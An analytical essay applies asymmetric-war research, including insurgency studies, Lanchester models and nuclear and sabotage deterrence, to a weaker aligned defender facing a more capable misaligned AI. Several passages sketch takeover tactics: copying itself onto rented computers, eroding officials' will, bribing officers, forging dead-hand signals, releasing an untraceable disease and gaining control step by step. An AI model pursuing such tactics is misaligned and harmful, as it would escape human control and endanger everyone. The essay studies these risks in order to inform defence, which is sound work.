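Finding a mismatch takes planning, and the guerrillas in these wars were short of arms but not of able planners. The leaders in Hanoi had to study their defeats, work out what American units could not do and move their resources before the Americans adjusted. A defender whose AI is worse than its opponent's at this kind of reasoning lacks the planning ability that the successful weaker sides had. Arreguín-Toft does not discuss AI, so this is an inference from his theory, but it seems to be the most important one for the comparison.

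While a misaligned AI still had few material resources of its own, the defenders would be the stronger side, and a mismatch between the two sides' approaches would favour the AI. It might avoid open confrontation, run copies of itself on rented computers, and try to weaken the will of officials and voters, leaving the defenders' armoured divisions without a target. Governments and armies would also have the habits that Komer described, and could respond as slowly as the Americans did in Vietnam, against an opponent that plans better than the Viet Cong did.

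Later the AI might control its own factories and machines. If it became stronger in material as well, the defender would need a strategy mismatch that the AI could not foresee or could not counter.

Schu also criticizes the theory for assuming that the strong side attacks and the weak side reacts. Guerrilla movements often start the war themselves and force the government to fight an insurgency. A misaligned AI could likewise decide when and how the conflict began, before the defenders knew there was one.

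### An opponent that predicts and adapts faster

Arreguín-Toft writes that every strategy has an ideal counterstrategy, so a side that can predict its enemy's choice greatly improves its chances. His win rates allow a rough estimate of the effect if war is treated as a game in which each side picks a direct or an indirect approach. The weak side wins 63.6 percent of the time if the approaches differ and 23.2 percent if they match. If neither side can predict the other, half the pairings are mismatches and the weak side wins about 43 percent of the time. If the strong side correctly guesses the weak side's approach four times in five and matches it, the weak side wins 31 percent. If the strong side always guesses correctly, the weak side wins 23 percent.

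The weak side could make itself unpredictable by tossing a coin, as Weisiger's defender does to choose between two mountain passes. But building a guerrilla movement or an army takes years, and the strong side can watch it happen and adapt its own approach.

So speed matters more than secrecy. Suppose a defender needs a year to change its approach and its opponent needs a month to follow. The defender then has a mismatch for one month in every twelve, and by the same rough method it wins about 27 percent of the time, barely more than if it had never changed. In Arreguín-Toft's wars, the strong side often took longer to change than the weak side. A more capable AI could well change faster than a weaker one, particularly if it needed only new software or instructions.

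Research on games also suggests that choosing the right style can't make up for a large gap in skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) study games such as Go and StarCraft and distinguish general strength, where a better player beats a worse one, from style, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. They propose that style matters most among mediocre players and less as players get stronger, because the best players have few weaknesses for a style to exploit. A plot of the possible ways of playing, with strength as height and the importance of style as width, is shaped like a spinning top.

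The researchers, then at DeepMind, prove that a game like Go contains cycles of this kind that are at least 2^1000 strategies long. Their construction is artificial, since the two players use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then steer the game to the result that a prearranged table assigns to that pair. Nobody who wanted to win would play like this, so the proof shows only that mediocre play can contain huge cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues also examined nine games for the proposed spinning top shape, and they report that it appeared.

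*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found a similar pattern among people. In games played on Lichess in 2020, rock-paper-scissors cycles were most common at middle ratings and became rarer towards the top.

In the simplest version of the model, players fall into layers, and any player beats everyone in the layers below. Choosing a style helps only against opponents in the same layer. If conflict with an AI worked this way, a defender slightly behind could still gain from a mismatch, but one a full layer behind would lose whatever style it chose. Both sides would also have less room for mismatches as they became more capable. But like the comparison with chess, the model leaves out resources, and a defender may start with far more of them.

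### Where a mismatch could hold

The Americans in Vietnam understood fairly well what the guerrillas were doing, and the mismatch still worked. A mismatch against a more capable AI would also have to work even though the AI understood it completely. It is most likely to work when countering it depends on something slow and physical.

In a small example from December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies sent staff to the substations to close the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. Even if the hackers had known exactly what the staff were doing, they could not have stopped them, because they had no one at the substations. A more fully automated grid might have stayed down for longer. Lyall and Wilson describe this kind of opening, in which the side with more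 primitive methods gains because its opponent has prepared for something else.

A defender could prepare for the same thing in other fields, for example by keeping manual valves, paper orders, and factories that can run without outside networks. An AI that was strong in software would then have to win with machines or human helpers on site, and moving those takes time however well it plans. The protection would weaken as the AI gained robots or recruited people. The defender would also have to give up some of the efficiency of automation in advance.

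Uneven abilities give a defender another chance. KataGo, one of the best Go programs, is far stronger than any human player. In 2022 researchers trained a second program solely to beat it, and the second program won more than 90 percent of its games by luring KataGo into a type of position that it misjudged. Amateurs could easily beat the second program, so KataGo, the second program and the amateurs formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle across a vast gap in general skill, which the model of neat layers rules out. One strong amateur then learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. Czarnecki and colleagues mention a similar case, the exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

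The researchers could do this because they played KataGo an enormous number of times and it learned nothing between games. When KataGo's developers trained it against the trick, newly trained attackers found other weaknesses, but each took another long search against the improved program. A misaligned AI would be unlikely to give its opponents that much practice, and it might correct a mistake after a single loss.

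The company that built the AI would normally still have a copy, though. The defenders could use a less capable AI to search that copy for blind spots for as long as they had time, as the Go researchers did with a program that amateurs could beat. The copy would go out of date as the AI retrained itself, so they would need to find the weaknesses early and save them for moments when using one could settle the conflict.

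## Staying power: whether the stronger side would give up

Most of the strong sides that lost asymmetric wars could have gone on fighting. France still had a large army when it gave up Algeria, and at its peak, the American force in Vietnam was about a quarter of one percent of the American population. Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* tries to explain why such countries stop. If a misaligned AI would stop for similar reasons, a weaker aligned AI could survive without defeating it, as long as winning would take more resources than the misaligned AI thought worthwhile.

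### A limited war for one side, a total war for the other

Mack first notes that Vietnamese and Algerian fighters could not invade France or the United States. They could destroy units in the field, but the strong side was physically able to send more. People in Paris and Washington were in no danger, so the war was one government aim among many. The Vietnamese had foreign troops in their country, and for them the war came before everything else. Mack calls the war "total" for them and "limited" for the outside power.

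A weak side in this position first has to avoid losing, which means refusing battle on the enemy's terms. Then it has to inflict losses steadily. The strong side must spread its troops out to hold territory, and small garrisons are easy to attack. Concentrating them leaves other areas unguarded. It can solve the problem by sending more troops, but that takes conscription and higher taxes, and the people drafted and taxed begin to ask what the war is for. If the government withdraws some troops to calm them, the remaining garrisons become weaker. Eventually the quarrel over the war gets in the way of everything else the government wants to do.

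On this account, a battle matters mainly for its effect on politics at home. When the Vietminh, the communist-led independence movement, took the French base at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the defeat involved only about 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina, and the United States was paying most of the cost of the war. Even so, the French government could not continue fighting. The communists lost heavily in the Tet Offensive of 1968, but afterwards the US government for the first time refused its generals' request for more men, about 200,000, and President Johnson decided not to run again.

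Low stakes also affect what soldiers and citizens will tolerate. In the last years in Vietnam, American soldiers mutinied, deserted in large numbers and sometimes murdered officers who sent them on dangerous patrols. Mack contrasts the American protests against napalm with British acceptance of the bombing of German cities in the Second World War. He thinks the reactions differed because people question their own side's methods less when they believe their survival is at stake, not because the British were more callous.

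Dictatorships have also given up, though most of the powers that did so were democracies. Mack expected the costs of war to divide a dictatorship's ruling elite, and his test case was Portugal, which was still fighting in Africa when he wrote. He described a split between defenders of the empire and younger technocrats who wanted to join the European Community. Before his article appeared, Portuguese officers overthrew the regime, largely because of the African wars, and the new government let the colonies go. The Soviet Union also left Afghanistan in 1989 without an election to force it out. But it crushed the Hungarians in 1956 and the Czechoslovaks in 1968, when its leaders believed their own security was at risk.

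### Three objections to Mack

Arreguín-Toft accepts that strong sides can lose patience but raises three objections to Mack's explanation.

Mack infers how much a country cares about a war from how strong it is, but strong countries often care a great deal about small wars. Before the Boer War, British leaders reasoned that the empire depended on India, India on the sea route around the Cape, and the Cape on controlling two small republics inland. American leaders came to see South Vietnam as a test of whether other countries could trust their promises. Arreguín-Toft thinks they limited the war because they feared Chinese intervention and a third world war, not because they cared little about the result. He also traces North Vietnam's resolve more to nationalism and anger at the bombing than to its being the weaker side.

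Arreguín-Toft's second objection is that impatience takes time to build up, and Mack doesn't adequately explain why some of these wars drag on while others end in weeks. Mack's explanation is guerrilla warfare, but many weak sides fight in other ways, and some guerrillas lose quickly. Arreguín-Toft thinks the difference is strategy. In his data, wars lasted 2.69 years on average when the two sides' approaches matched and 4.86 years when they didn't. A very powerful country expects to win fast, so a delay embarrasses its leaders, who then either escalate or look incompetent.

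If a gap in power were enough to produce a gap in resolve, weak sides should have won about as often in 1850 as in 1950, but they did not. A supporter of Mack could borrow MacDonald's argument that colonial politics changed, but would then be conceding that the imbalance of power is not enough to explain the result.

The first objection matters most for AI. If strength doesn't determine how much a side cares about winning, then we can't infer whether a misaligned AI would give up from the fact that it is far more capable than its opponents, and we would have to know its goals.

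### Aims that need the other side's cooperation

Patricia Sullivan, who studied what strong sides want, surveyed all 122 wars and military interventions after 1945 in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. These powers failed to achieve their objectives in 39 percent of cases, or about 48 of them (University of Georgia, *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*).

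For each case, Sullivan recorded whether the opponent was a state or a guerrilla or terrorist group, and whether each side had an ally. She also placed the strong side's main aim on a scale. At one end are aims that brute force alone can achieve, such as driving Iraq's army out of Kuwait in 1991 or overthrowing Saddam Hussein in 2003. At the other end are aims that require the target to comply, such as getting a population to stop helping insurgents and accept a new government. She found that the type of aim was the most important factor.

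Patricia L. Sullivan found that military interventions with brute-force aims lasted 15 months on average and 75 percent succeeded, according to her Scholars Strategy Network profile. Those that depended on compliance lasted 36 months, and the intervening power eventually achieved its main aim in less than half of them.

In Iraq, Sullivan's model gave the United States an almost 70 percent chance of removing the regime, but just under 26 percent once the aim became keeping a new government in power. The model also gave the Soviet Union a 7 percent chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 percent chance in the 1991 Gulf War. It was right in 80 percent of conflicts, a moderate improvement on the 61 percent it would have gotten right by always predicting that the major power would win.

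Sullivan doubts that resolve explains much by itself. Many analysts expected a hard war in 1991 against a determined Iraqi army, but the Iraqis lost within weeks. Her own explanation, in *At What Price Victory?* (2008), is that each government has a limit on the losses it will accept for its aim. If its losses are much greater than it expected, it reaches that limit and withdraws. A government can estimate fairly well what it will take to destroy an army, but much less well what it will take to make a population cooperate, so it is more likely to start wars of the second kind and later abandon them.

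*Great Powers, Small Wars* (Deriglazova, 2014) supports part of Mack's argument. It studied British decolonisation and the Iraq war that began in 2003, and found that economics, domestic politics and international factors shaped events more than military capacity and strategy did. Another study by Sullivan, also listed by the Scholars Strategy Network, complicates a different part of the argument. It found that the public can be more concerned about the costs of withdrawing than the costs of fighting, and that support for an intervention already under way was higher when more than 10,000 ground troops were involved. A public may therefore tire of a war more slowly than its casualties alone would suggest.

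### Guerrillas depend on their enemy's restraint

A weak side can outlast a strong one only if its people survive. Guerrillas are betting on this when they leave their families within the enemy's reach.

The Boers made this bet explicitly. In March 1900 the British took Bloemfontein, the first of the two Boer capitals to fall. The surviving commanders met to decide whether to surrender and were closely divided. According to Arreguín-Toft, their faith in British civility tipped them towards guerrilla war. The concentration camps that followed killed more people than the fighting did on both sides together. After the welfare campaigner Emily Hobhouse reported on the camps in 1901, there was an outcry in Britain and conditions improved, but too late to save the republics. The Boers surrendered in May 1902.

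During the Algerian war, French public opinion turned against the army early enough to affect the outcome. French paratroopers broke the rebel network in Algiers in 1957, using torture on a large scale. News of the torture helped create opposition to the war in France, while in Algeria the torture stiffened resistance. Mack adds that most French people had little sympathy for the rebels and objected mainly to the war's toll on France. When the war began, François Mitterrand, then interior minister, said that "the only negotiation is war." In April 1962, about nine in ten French voters approved the agreement that led to Algeria's independence.

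The Algerian rebels thus benefited from a French public that could find out what its army was doing, could vote, and had little to lose by leaving Algeria. The European settlers had far more to lose, and some turned to terrorism against the French state to stop the withdrawal. Mack thought that settlers would often be more formidable opponents than the much stronger country behind them, because almost nothing would restrain them from using force.

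Some strong sides wanted the land but not the people on it. In 1904 the German commander in South West Africa, now Namibia, drove the Herero into the desert after they rebelled and ordered his troops to shoot those who came back. Most of the Herero died. They could not do Germany enough harm to make it give up the war. Berlin overruled the order after about two months, which limited the killing, though very late. Chancellor Bülow's reasons included damage to Germany's reputation and the colony's need for African labour.

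### Would a misaligned AI get tired of fighting?

Neither Mack nor Sullivan writes about AI. Their findings, applied to it in the most natural way, suggest that the defender would be at a disadvantage.

Killing everyone would be the purest brute-force aim, since it needs nobody's cooperation. Seizing control of governments, factories and power stations is also close to that end of Sullivan's scale, at least if the AI has machines to run them. The reason for the pattern should hold for an AI too, since an opponent that can take what it wants directly doesn't have to wait for anyone to give in. But the 75 percent success rate she found can't be carried over, because it comes from states with large armies fighting for limited aims.

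A misaligned AI would also have no voters, conscripts or taxpayers to tire of the war. Copies of one AI might disagree with each other, as Portugal's elite did, or report each other to humans, as Davidson hopes. But if they have the same goals, there may be no faction that wants peace.

A stronger misaligned AI might not be fighting a limited war. People who discovered it was misaligned would try to shut it down or retrain it, and it would have no safe homeland to withdraw to. Its position would be closer to that of Algeria's settlers than to France's. To get it to accept a compromise, a defender would have to offer it a way to survive the compromise. White minority governments in Rhodesia and South Africa had similar stakes and fought for years before negotiating. They negotiated under heavy outside pressure, though, and they expected to be alive afterwards.

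Sullivan's work suggests a further problem. Strong sides often gave up because they had misjudged what winning would take. An AI that predicts better than a government would make this mistake less often, so it would tend to avoid wars it would later want to abandon. A defender would therefore be less likely to exhaust the AI once a war had begun, and more likely to convince it beforehand that the war was not worth fighting.

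There are also reasons to think that an AI might not press its advantage, and they depend on what it wants and what it still needs:

- **Limited aims.** An AI might want something that people could give it cheaply, such as continued operation or a share of computing power. It would then be in the position of a great power in a small war, with little reason to pay a high price for total victory.
- **Dependence on people.** Until robots can run mines, chip factories and power grids, an AI would need workers to do it. That makes its aim a matter of compliance, the kind that major powers failed to achieve more often than not. Workers can strike, sabotage equipment or do their jobs badly.
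- **Other uses for its resources.** Fighting takes computers and energy that the AI could use to grow.

None of these protections is secure. Limited aims protect the defender only if the AI doesn't see people as a threat to those aims. The AI stops depending on people once robots are good enough to replace them, and until then it might pay its workers instead of coercing them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an escaped AI that doesn't need workers at all. It hacks humanoid robots, has them release several biological weapons, and then rebuilds the infrastructure under its own control over a period far longer than a human life. The scenario assumes that the surviving robots could keep themselves and the AI's computers running long enough to do this. Current factories depend on such long supply chains that an early AI would be taking a large risk.

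Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes a similar argument that the stronger side may have better uses for its resources. It separates an advantage that lets a state win against any opponent from one that lets it win while losing and risking almost nothing. If the United States had only the first kind, it might still leave China alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from explosive economic growth, forgo gains from trade and put American cities at some risk. The same would apply to an AI with many profitable things to do. But people who remain free can build another AI to compete with it, and conquest takes fewer resources and carries less risk as the AI gets stronger, so it may only postpone the war.

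Staying power also depends on the weaker side wanting to go on. Mack thinks foreign occupation usually unites people, but only if they think resistance can succeed and the threat falls on all of them. In most of occupied Europe during the Second World War, the majority saw surrender as the better option until Germany began to lose. Communists often led the resistance, because surrender meant death for them. An AI that threatened everyone equally would give people a strong reason to unite. If it offered good terms to some countries or companies, many of them might stay out of the fight, as the Spaniards found in Mexico.

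### Threatening to sabotage the AI

If the stronger side won't tire, the defender can still try to deter it by making sure that winning would do it more harm than good. The best-known deterrence proposal for AI comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Suppose one country races to build a superintelligence. It could lose control of the system, which would put every other country in danger, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate them all. Its rivals therefore have strong reasons to stop the project whichever outcome they expect, and the country should expect them to try.

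The means escalate in steps. Spies find out what the project is doing. Saboteurs and hackers then degrade the training so that the finished model performs badly, leaving few traces. If that fails, rivals can openly attack the cooling systems or power plants, and then bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. They think MAIM already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend that countries make the steps of escalation clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that a rival doesn't bomb a site that only runs a chatbot.

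Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival:

- China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 percent).
- If so, it attacks American AI projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months (about 60 percent).
- The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

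Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. Delaney's doubts are mostly about the second and third steps. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, and a country could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without crossing an obvious line. China may fear American retaliation, or may expect to copy American advances before the gap gets dangerous. The United States might not believe the threat, or might move its training underground or spread it over many sites. Some of these doubts have answers. For example, NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a member to shoot it down, and the uncertainty still deters Russia to some degree.

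Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal applies before a lagging defender exists. It is meant to deter the government or company that might build a dangerous AI, not the AI itself. They write that, like nuclear deterrence, it requires "that destabilizing AI capabilities be restricted to rational actors." They consider terrorists and other rogue actors less predictable, and recommend denying them the chips and models instead of trying to deter them. The escaped AI they describe behaves much like a rogue state, stealing money online and putting copies of itself in scattered data centres. They suggest that people may never regain control once a powerful AI has escaped.

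Sabotage could still help against a misaligned AI while it runs in a few known buildings. Bombing those buildings could defeat it even if the threat of bombing didn't deter it. Once the AI had copied itself widely, governments would have to destroy so much of the world's computing infrastructure that they would also badly hurt themselves, so the threat would be useful only if it deterred the AI.

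### Nuclear weapons against a more capable opponent

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a weaker side deterring a stronger one, and in Barak's example North Korea does this with a small arsenal. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) asks whether nuclear deterrence would still work if one country had artificial general intelligence and the other did not.

Deterrence between nuclear powers depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after being hit first. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that superintelligent AI could remove this ability by finding the other side's weapons with better sensors and disabling them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are unsure. Nuclear weapons use old, simple technology and are not connected to networks. The United States keeps many of them on submarines, and seawater limits how far engine noise carries,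 no matter how intelligent the listener is. The systems that pass on launch orders may be easier to attack.

Goldstein and Salib also expect the weaker country to adapt. It could let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not paralyse its forces. It could build a "dead hand", a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly sends it a coded signal to hold. It could also hide a large nuclear stockpile on its own territory and threaten to set it off there, which might cause a nuclear winter. Missile defences would not help, because no missile would have to get through them. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous, since each makes an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

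A basic nuclear threat requires only modest capability, which makes it very attractive to a lagging defender. Finding a strategy mismatch takes a good planner, but a 1950s bomb in a submarine is dangerous whichever side plans better. The defender does need planning ability to keep the threat intact, because a misaligned AI might bribe or deceive officers, forge the signal that tells a dead-hand system not to launch, or trick one nuclear power into attacking another.

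Even a secure arsenal deters only some threats. American nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody believed the United States would risk its own cities to stop the invasion. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a country that lost the race for general AI could still protect its own territory but not its influence elsewhere. An AI facing a nuclear-armed humanity could exploit the same limit by acquiring companies, money and official responsibilities one step at a time, with no step serious enough to justify a nuclear war. It could also release a disease without revealing who had made it, so humanity would not know whom to retaliate against.

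### What deterrence assumes about the stronger side

These proposals are written about states, whose leaders want their country to survive. But deterrence only requires that the stronger side want something the defender can damage, and expect to end up with less of it by attacking than by holding back. The stronger side doesn't have to feel fear or value its survival for its own sake. A very capable AI could well be closer to the "rational" opponent these proposals assume than most governments are. The harder questions are what its goals are and how much of what it needs the defender could damage.

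A misaligned AI's goals strongly affect whether it would attack. Suppose it controls 1 percent of the world's resources in peace, and an attack would give it either everything or nothing. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last, peace is worth 1 percent of the maximum. It then attacks whenever it thinks its chance of winning is above 1 percent, and hardly any defender could guarantee to keep its chance below that. Now suppose it values additional resources less and less, so that its 1 percent already gives it 90 percent of everything it wants. It then attacks only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 90 percent, and a defender with a few protected submarines might keep it below that level.

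The calculation leaves out some choices, such as waiting until the AI's chances improve or finding a way to win without damaging what it values. But the calculation does explain why the same arsenal might restrain one misaligned AI and have no effect on another, equally capable one. Governments tend to resemble the AI that would be restrained, since they already have most of what they want and could lose it. Nobody can yet say with confidence which kind a misaligned AI would be, and its owners might not discover its goals before it acted.

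The second condition is easier to examine because it concerns physical things. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage power grids and electronics across a continent, including data centres. Delaney estimates that a small number would set a country's AI development back by years. Any AI that depended on those data centres would have a lot to lose. But the people making the threat would also lose electricity, refrigeration and clean water, and many of them would die. Nuclear winter is an even less effective threat to an AI, because it kills mainly by ruining harvests, and an AI doesn't need food.

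People would carry out such a threat only if they believed they were about to lose everything anyway, and an AI that understood this would try to keep them from believing it. The defender would be in a better position if it could destroy the AI's chips and power supply and still keep its own people alive, for example with separate grids, stored food and hospitals that work without networks. The threat would then be credible earlier in a conflict, while the AI still depended on equipment it could neither hide nor replace.

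## Terrain and sanctuary: which side can hide

Enemies can threaten any equipment an AI cannot hide, just as they can threaten a guerrilla camp that isn't hidden. Arreguín-Toft argues that guerrillas need both a sanctuary, physical or political, and the support of the people around them. A strong side that can remove either one doesn't have to get better at fighting guerrillas.

Mao compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the sea they swim in. Arreguín-Toft extends the comparison, arguing that the strong side must either make the sea transparent or dry it up by killing, expelling or imprisoning the people.

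### How Russia removed a forest

From 1830 to 1859 the Russian Empire fought the Murid War to conquer the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus Mountains. Only heavy artillery could break their mountain fortresses, and the Russians had to bring it through the beech forests of Chechnya. Chechen marksmen shot at the columns from among the trees and disappeared before the Russians could counter-attack. For years the Russians lost men and ran short of supplies without making progress.

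The Russians eventually cut down so much forest that Chechnya was almost bare, and by 1859 they could get their guns close enough to destroy the strongholds. Resistance soon collapsed. Arreguín-Toft counts the deliberate destruction of an enemy's natural environment as a violation of the laws of war, so in his scheme this was an indirect attack on an indirect defence, a pairing he expects strong sides to win.

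Clearing the forest was only part of why Russia won. The end of the Crimean War in 1856 freed Russian troops for the Caucasus, and Arreguín-Toft lists the Murid War among eight conflicts in which conciliation, such as bribes, amnesties or power sharing, affected the outcome. Still, the forest protected the Chechens only until the Russians decided that clearing it was worth the work. An opponent with many tireless machines might decide that much sooner.

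### A place to hide, or a sponsor?

Connable and Libicki (2010) studied 89 insurgencies in RAND's *How Insurgencies End*. Insurgents with a sanctuary won 23 of 52 cases (44 percent), and those without one won 3 of 22 (14 percent). The study describes these cases as decided, but only 54 of the 89 insurgencies had an outright winner, so the 74 cases must include some that ended in compromise. The 30-point gap is still larger than the roughly 20 points the researchers would attribute to chance in samples this size.

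Whether the host is willing may matter more than the refuge itself. Insurgents who sheltered in a country that didn't want them but was too weak to throw them out did no better than average. A willing host often gives much more than shelter. According to RAND's summary of the same 89 cases, insurgents with a state sponsor won twice for every loss, while those whose sponsor withdrew completely won once for every four losses. The study's example of a withdrawal is the Greek communists, who lost their civil war in 1949 after Yugoslavia closed its border to them. RAND judges that a refuge inside the country at war may be as valuable as one a neighbour offers willingly.

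*Victory Has a Thousand Fathers* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2010) examined the 30 most recent finished insurgencies from the same list, all between 1978 and 2008. Governments won 8 and lost 22, though nine of the losses were compromises that favoured the insurgents. The study compared how well each government cut off the insurgents' recruits, equipment, money, intelligence and sanctuary. All eight winners disrupted at least three of these, and none of the 22 losers disrupted more than two.

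Popular insurgents usually had good supplies too, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. In five of the 30 wars, however, the insurgents had one without the other. The governments of Moldova, Rwanda and Tajikistan had most of the local population on their side but failed to stop supplies from abroad, and lost. Turkey and Croatia lacked popular support in the areas where they were fighting but cut off the insurgents' supplies, and won. RAND concludes that the population is the key to an insurgency only if it is the insurgents' main source of supplies.

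A perfect record in 30 cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose some of their factors after a first look at the same data. An army that is winning for other reasons will also capture more weapons and frighten off more recruits, and sponsors may prefer insurgents who already look likely to win. Connable and Libicki similarly warn that outside support goes along with victory without necessarily causing it.

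Jeffrey Record, who taught strategy at the US Air War College, made the strongest claim for foreign help in *Beating Goliath* (2007), arguing that weaker sides rarely win without it. The American colonists, for example, had French money, weapons and soldiers, and a French fleet trapped the British army at Yorktown. Arreguín-Toft's finding that a strategy mismatch helped even unaided weak sides is consistent with this, because he compared unaided sides only with one another. They could have gained from a mismatch and still won less often than sides with a sponsor.

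If Record is right, a lagging defender has a problem few guerrillas have had, because a misaligned AI that threatened everyone would leave no outside power to sponsor the defender. The nearest substitutes would be countries the AI had not yet attacked, or another company's AI, and they would have to be willing to join a war they could still hope to avoid.

### How well a weak force has to hide

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two forces wear each other down. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) describes the two standard versions. With aimed fire, soldiers can see their targets, so a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it. With unaimed fire, soldiers shoot into an area where the enemy might be, so a side's losses also depend on how many of its own soldiers are in that area.

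Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, applied a mixture of the two to ambushes. The guerrillas see the regular soldiers, who can only fire back into the trees. Let G be the number of guerrillas and R the number of regulars:

- dG/dt = −aRG
- dR/dt = −bG

Here b is the number of regulars that each guerrilla kills per day. The constant a measures how well the regulars' fire covers the area, so it shrinks as the guerrillas spread over more ground.

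*Lanchester combat models*, an introduction for teachers and students, cautions that mixing aimed and unaimed fire makes the equations nonlinear and perhaps too hard for school pupils. Working out who wins is easier than working out when. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dG/dR = (a/b)R, and time drops out. Integrating from the starting numbers G₀ and R₀ gives:

b(G₀ − G) = (a/2)(R₀² − R²)

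Both sides reach zero together if bG₀ = aR₀²/2. If the left-hand side is larger, the guerrillas win.

Now suppose that regulars and guerrillas are equally deadly when they can see their targets. In the open, each regular would also kill b enemies a day. Against hidden guerrillas, each regular starts by killing only aG₀ a day. If hiding cuts the kill rate by a factor h, then aG₀ = b/h, and putting this into the break-even condition gives:

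h = ½ × (R₀/G₀)²

If 100 guerrillas fight 1,000 regulars, hiding has to cut the regulars' kill rate 50-fold for the guerrillas to fight to a draw. With a 60-fold cut, the guerrillas destroy the whole regular force and have about 17 fighters left. With a 40-fold cut, they are wiped out and about 450 regulars survive. If the regulars outnumber them a hundred to one, the guerrillas need a 5,000-fold cut to draw.

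The weak side's main difficulty is that how well it must hide depends on the square of the strong side's numbers. If the strong side doubles, the guerrillas have to hide four times as well. The requirement also rises in proportion to how deadly each regular is compared with each guerrilla, so 100 guerrillas facing 1,000 regulars who are each ten times as deadly would have to hide well enough to cut the regulars' effectiveness 500-fold.

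Good information about where the guerrillas are is more dangerous to them than good weapons. Suppose the regulars know exactly where the guerrillas are for a small share of the time, when they can fire as if the guerrillas were in the open, and hit nobody the rest of the time. On average, their fire then behaves like weak aimed fire, and the two sides break even when that share is (G₀/R₀)².

| Regulars per guerrilla | Cut in kill rate needed to break even | Share of time the regulars may know where the guerrillas are |
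|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5-fold | 4% |
| 10 | 50-fold | 1% |
| 100 | 5,000-fold | 0.01% |

One informer who is right one day in a hundred would be enough to cancel the guerrillas' advantage at ten to one.

Guerrillas get around the square law by never fighting the whole enemy force at once. If the 1,000 regulars hold ten separate posts, the 100 guerrillas can attack one post of 100 on equal terms and leave before help comes. Deitchman showed that guerrillas could beat regulars with the overall advantage in numbers and weapons, as long as their tactics made up for their weaknesses. The regulars could also win by choosing the right weapons, tactics and unit size. But he did not think governments could win with small forces, and he found the high ratios of troops to guerrillas in successful campaigns extremely difficult to reduce.

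### What the model leaves out

Deitchman's equations don't account for people joining, surrendering or going home. Real wars of this kind usually end long before either side reaches zero troops, often because a distant government gives up. The model also holds the coefficient *a* constant, which leaves out the regulars learning the ground, recruiting informers or cutting down the forest.

The model also leaves out civilians, so the regulars' unaimed fire never brings the guerrillas new recruits. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025), one of several later versions, adds collateral damage to the equations.

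Computers are even less like the soldiers the equations describe. But the calculation does isolate two questions for a lagging defender: how much its hiding places would reduce the harm a stronger opponent could do, and how often the opponent would find it anyway.

### What a lagging defender could hide

The defender's terrain consists of machines, the energy to run them, and people. The table shows how well each can be hidden and how a more capable opponent might find or take it.

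| Terrain | How well it hides | How a more capable opponent could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Badly: they are large, hot and on public record | Through their networks, or by physical attack |
| Power stations | Badly, though small generators and solar panels are scattered | Through control software, or by physical attack |
| Chips | Well in storage, less well in use, when they draw power and send data | Through sales records, theft, or control of the few factories that make new ones |
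| Offline systems | Well against a search over the internet | Through deceived or bribed staff, or tampered equipment |
| Physical distance | Not at all against software | With robots, vehicles or missiles, which take time to arrive |
| Human institutions | Partly: much of what people know is in conversation and habit | Through phones, cameras and records, or by impersonation and persuasion |

The most powerful parts of the defence are the easiest to find. Developers train the strongest models on many thousands of chips working together, and nobody can hide that many from a satellite or an electricity company. The defender could split its chips among small hidden sites and still run existing models, but it would have trouble training new ones. Sites kept offline could share discoveries only as fast as someone could carry them. Guerrillas who disperse can fight about as well as before, but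 a defender that hid its chips this way would fall further behind in capability.

Captured terrain is also worth more to a misaligned AI than the forest was to Russia, because the AI could run more copies of itself in a data centre it took over. The defender might therefore have to be ready to disable its own machines before losing them.

The people can't hide. Most of them live in cities and depend on water, food and electricity brought in from elsewhere. RAND's 89 cases suggest that insurgencies rarely succeed in urbanised, middle-income countries and do best in rural areas or a mix of rural and urban ones. A defender fighting for a whole modern society would be fighting in the kind of place where insurgents have mostly lost.

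Political sanctuary also looks weak, because it depends on the stronger side having a reason to stop at a border. The Taliban sheltered in Pakistan during the Afghan war, but American leaders kept most of their ground forces out because Pakistan had nuclear weapons and they needed its cooperation. The stronger AI might have similar reasons to leave a country alone, at least while it still needed something from that country.

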